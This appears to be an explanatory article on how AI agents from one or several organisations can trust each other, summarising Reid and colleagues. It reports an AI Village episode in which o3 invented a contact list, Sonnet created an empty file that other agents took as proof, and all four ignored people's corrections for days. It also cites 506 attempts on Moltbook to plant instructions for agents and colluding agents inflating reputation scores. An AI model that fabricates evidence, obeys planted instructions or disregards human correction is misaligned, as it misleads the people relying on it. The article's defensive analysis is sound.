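Reid and colleagues argue that an operator's controls depend on what rules the agents share. When one organisation runs all the agents, trust is based on provenance, meaning the agents accept each other because the same organisation deployed them. That organisation can set every agent's permissions, read every log and undo mistakes, but it can't guarantee that its agents are right.

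An episode in the AI Village shows how far a mistake can spread among agents with the same goal. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. All four spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have shown the agents that this one had no source.

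When several organisations' agents meet under shared rules, as in an online marketplace, trust is mediated, meaning that each organisation relies on the rules and on shared systems because it can't inspect the others' agents. Even honest agents may attach different meanings to the same words. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July.

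The order fits the agreed format and could pass identity and permission checks, so the agents can catch the mistake only by comparing what they think the order means. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree on definitions and that both agents restate the terms before they commit. They also recommend rules for problems that arise from conflicting objectives, including standards of conduct, a period for cancelling large transactions and a way to settle disputes.

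Organisations may also need a shared log, because each can normally see only its own agents' records. An organisation can sign its entries, which commits it to their accuracy but doesn't prove that the recorded actions took place.

In open environments, agents from different organisations share no rules. Reid and colleagues say trust there is either verified or absent, and advise operators to assume any unknown agent may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative.

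An operator may not know which of these settings it is in. A customer-service agent designed for people might be talking to a customer's agent, a pairing its operator has never tested. For now, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connect different agents on purpose, and they tightly restrict agents that deal with outsiders.

### Registries and the missing issuer

A registry of agents can help an agent find others and learn about them before they meet. The AI Village's agents have registered on two, a2aregistry.org and Mycelnet. They also publish descriptions of themselves in files that other agents can read. An agent that writes its own entry can exaggerate, so others have little reason to trust the entry unless the registry or someone else checks it.

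Project NANDA, based at MIT, is developing a registry of agents, run by many institutions, that would also record each agent's accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. Separate records of accuracy and timeliness would help a buyer that cares more about one than the other. But the scores would come from agents' reports about each other, so a group of agents could inflate one another's scores.

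A group of agents may have only one owner. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. A reputation system that treated each agent's review as independent would let an average owner supply 88 good reviews. If the system tied each agent to a verified owner, it could count those reviews as one, but verification often relies on official documents or phone numbers and is hard to do at scale.

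The technical standards for proving an agent's identity are mature, according to Reid and colleagues. As of August 2026, however, no widely trusted organisation issued the credentials. They compare this to secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that confirms that a website's operator controls its address. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have little incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and an agent run on someone's own computer may have no issuer at all.

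Withdrawing a credential is difficult because no central body can warn everyone who might rely on it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

Progress has been faster in payments, where banks and card networks already vouch for people. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. This helps establish who is paying and with whose permission, but not whether the agent chose well or the seller described the goods honestly.

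Agent2Agent is a common protocol that lets agents from different developers exchange messages, but the agents can still misunderstand or deceive each other. Reid and colleagues warn that the large AI vendors may adopt incompatible standards, or implement the same standard differently, which would make it harder for agents to use shared identity systems.

### Blanket distrust or calibrated trust

The main advantage of blanket distrust is that it doesn't rely on a model's judgement of its peers. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding one persuasive adversary to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Attacks are also common in some places. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, researchers found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents.

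An agent that distrusts everyone will ignore even the one colleague who knows that a job candidate has lost a licence. Operators who follow Reid and colleagues' advice to restrict an agent's tools and goals make it safer but less useful. Checking everything has drawbacks too, including the time people spend reviewing doubtful cases. Reviewers who face a constant stream of requests tend to approve them without much thought, so a rule that sends more cases to people can reduce the scrutiny each one gets.

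An agent with calibrated trust checks a report only when the check is worth its cost. Suppose acting on a false report would cost $200, and a check that always catches false reports costs $5. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the report is false exceeds 2.5%. If 1% of reports from an operator's own agents are false, compared with 10% from outside agents, the operator might require the check only for outside agents. If a false report would cost $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and the operator should check its own agents' reports too.

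An operator may have no good estimate of how often strangers' reports are false. An adversary that learns the threshold can also keep each lie just small enough to escape a check. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's total activity as well as its single actions, though they acknowledge that the right limits are hard to set.

Asking a second model to confirm an unfamiliar agent's claim may not be a very independent check. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The second model may therefore confirm a false claim because it makes the same mistake.

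Blanket distrust is much easier to justify for orders than for claims. An agent loses little by refusing orders from strangers, because its principal can still approve a reasonable request. It loses more by rejecting all their claims, because a stranger may know something that neither the agent nor its principal does.

A blanket rule doesn't work even for orders when one agent coordinates a team. The other agents have to follow the coordinator's instructions, but its authority should come from the operator's records, which each of them can check, not from its own claims. Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinator pass on only the permissions a task needs. This limits the damage the other agents can do by obeying a coordinator that is mistaken or controlled by an attacker.
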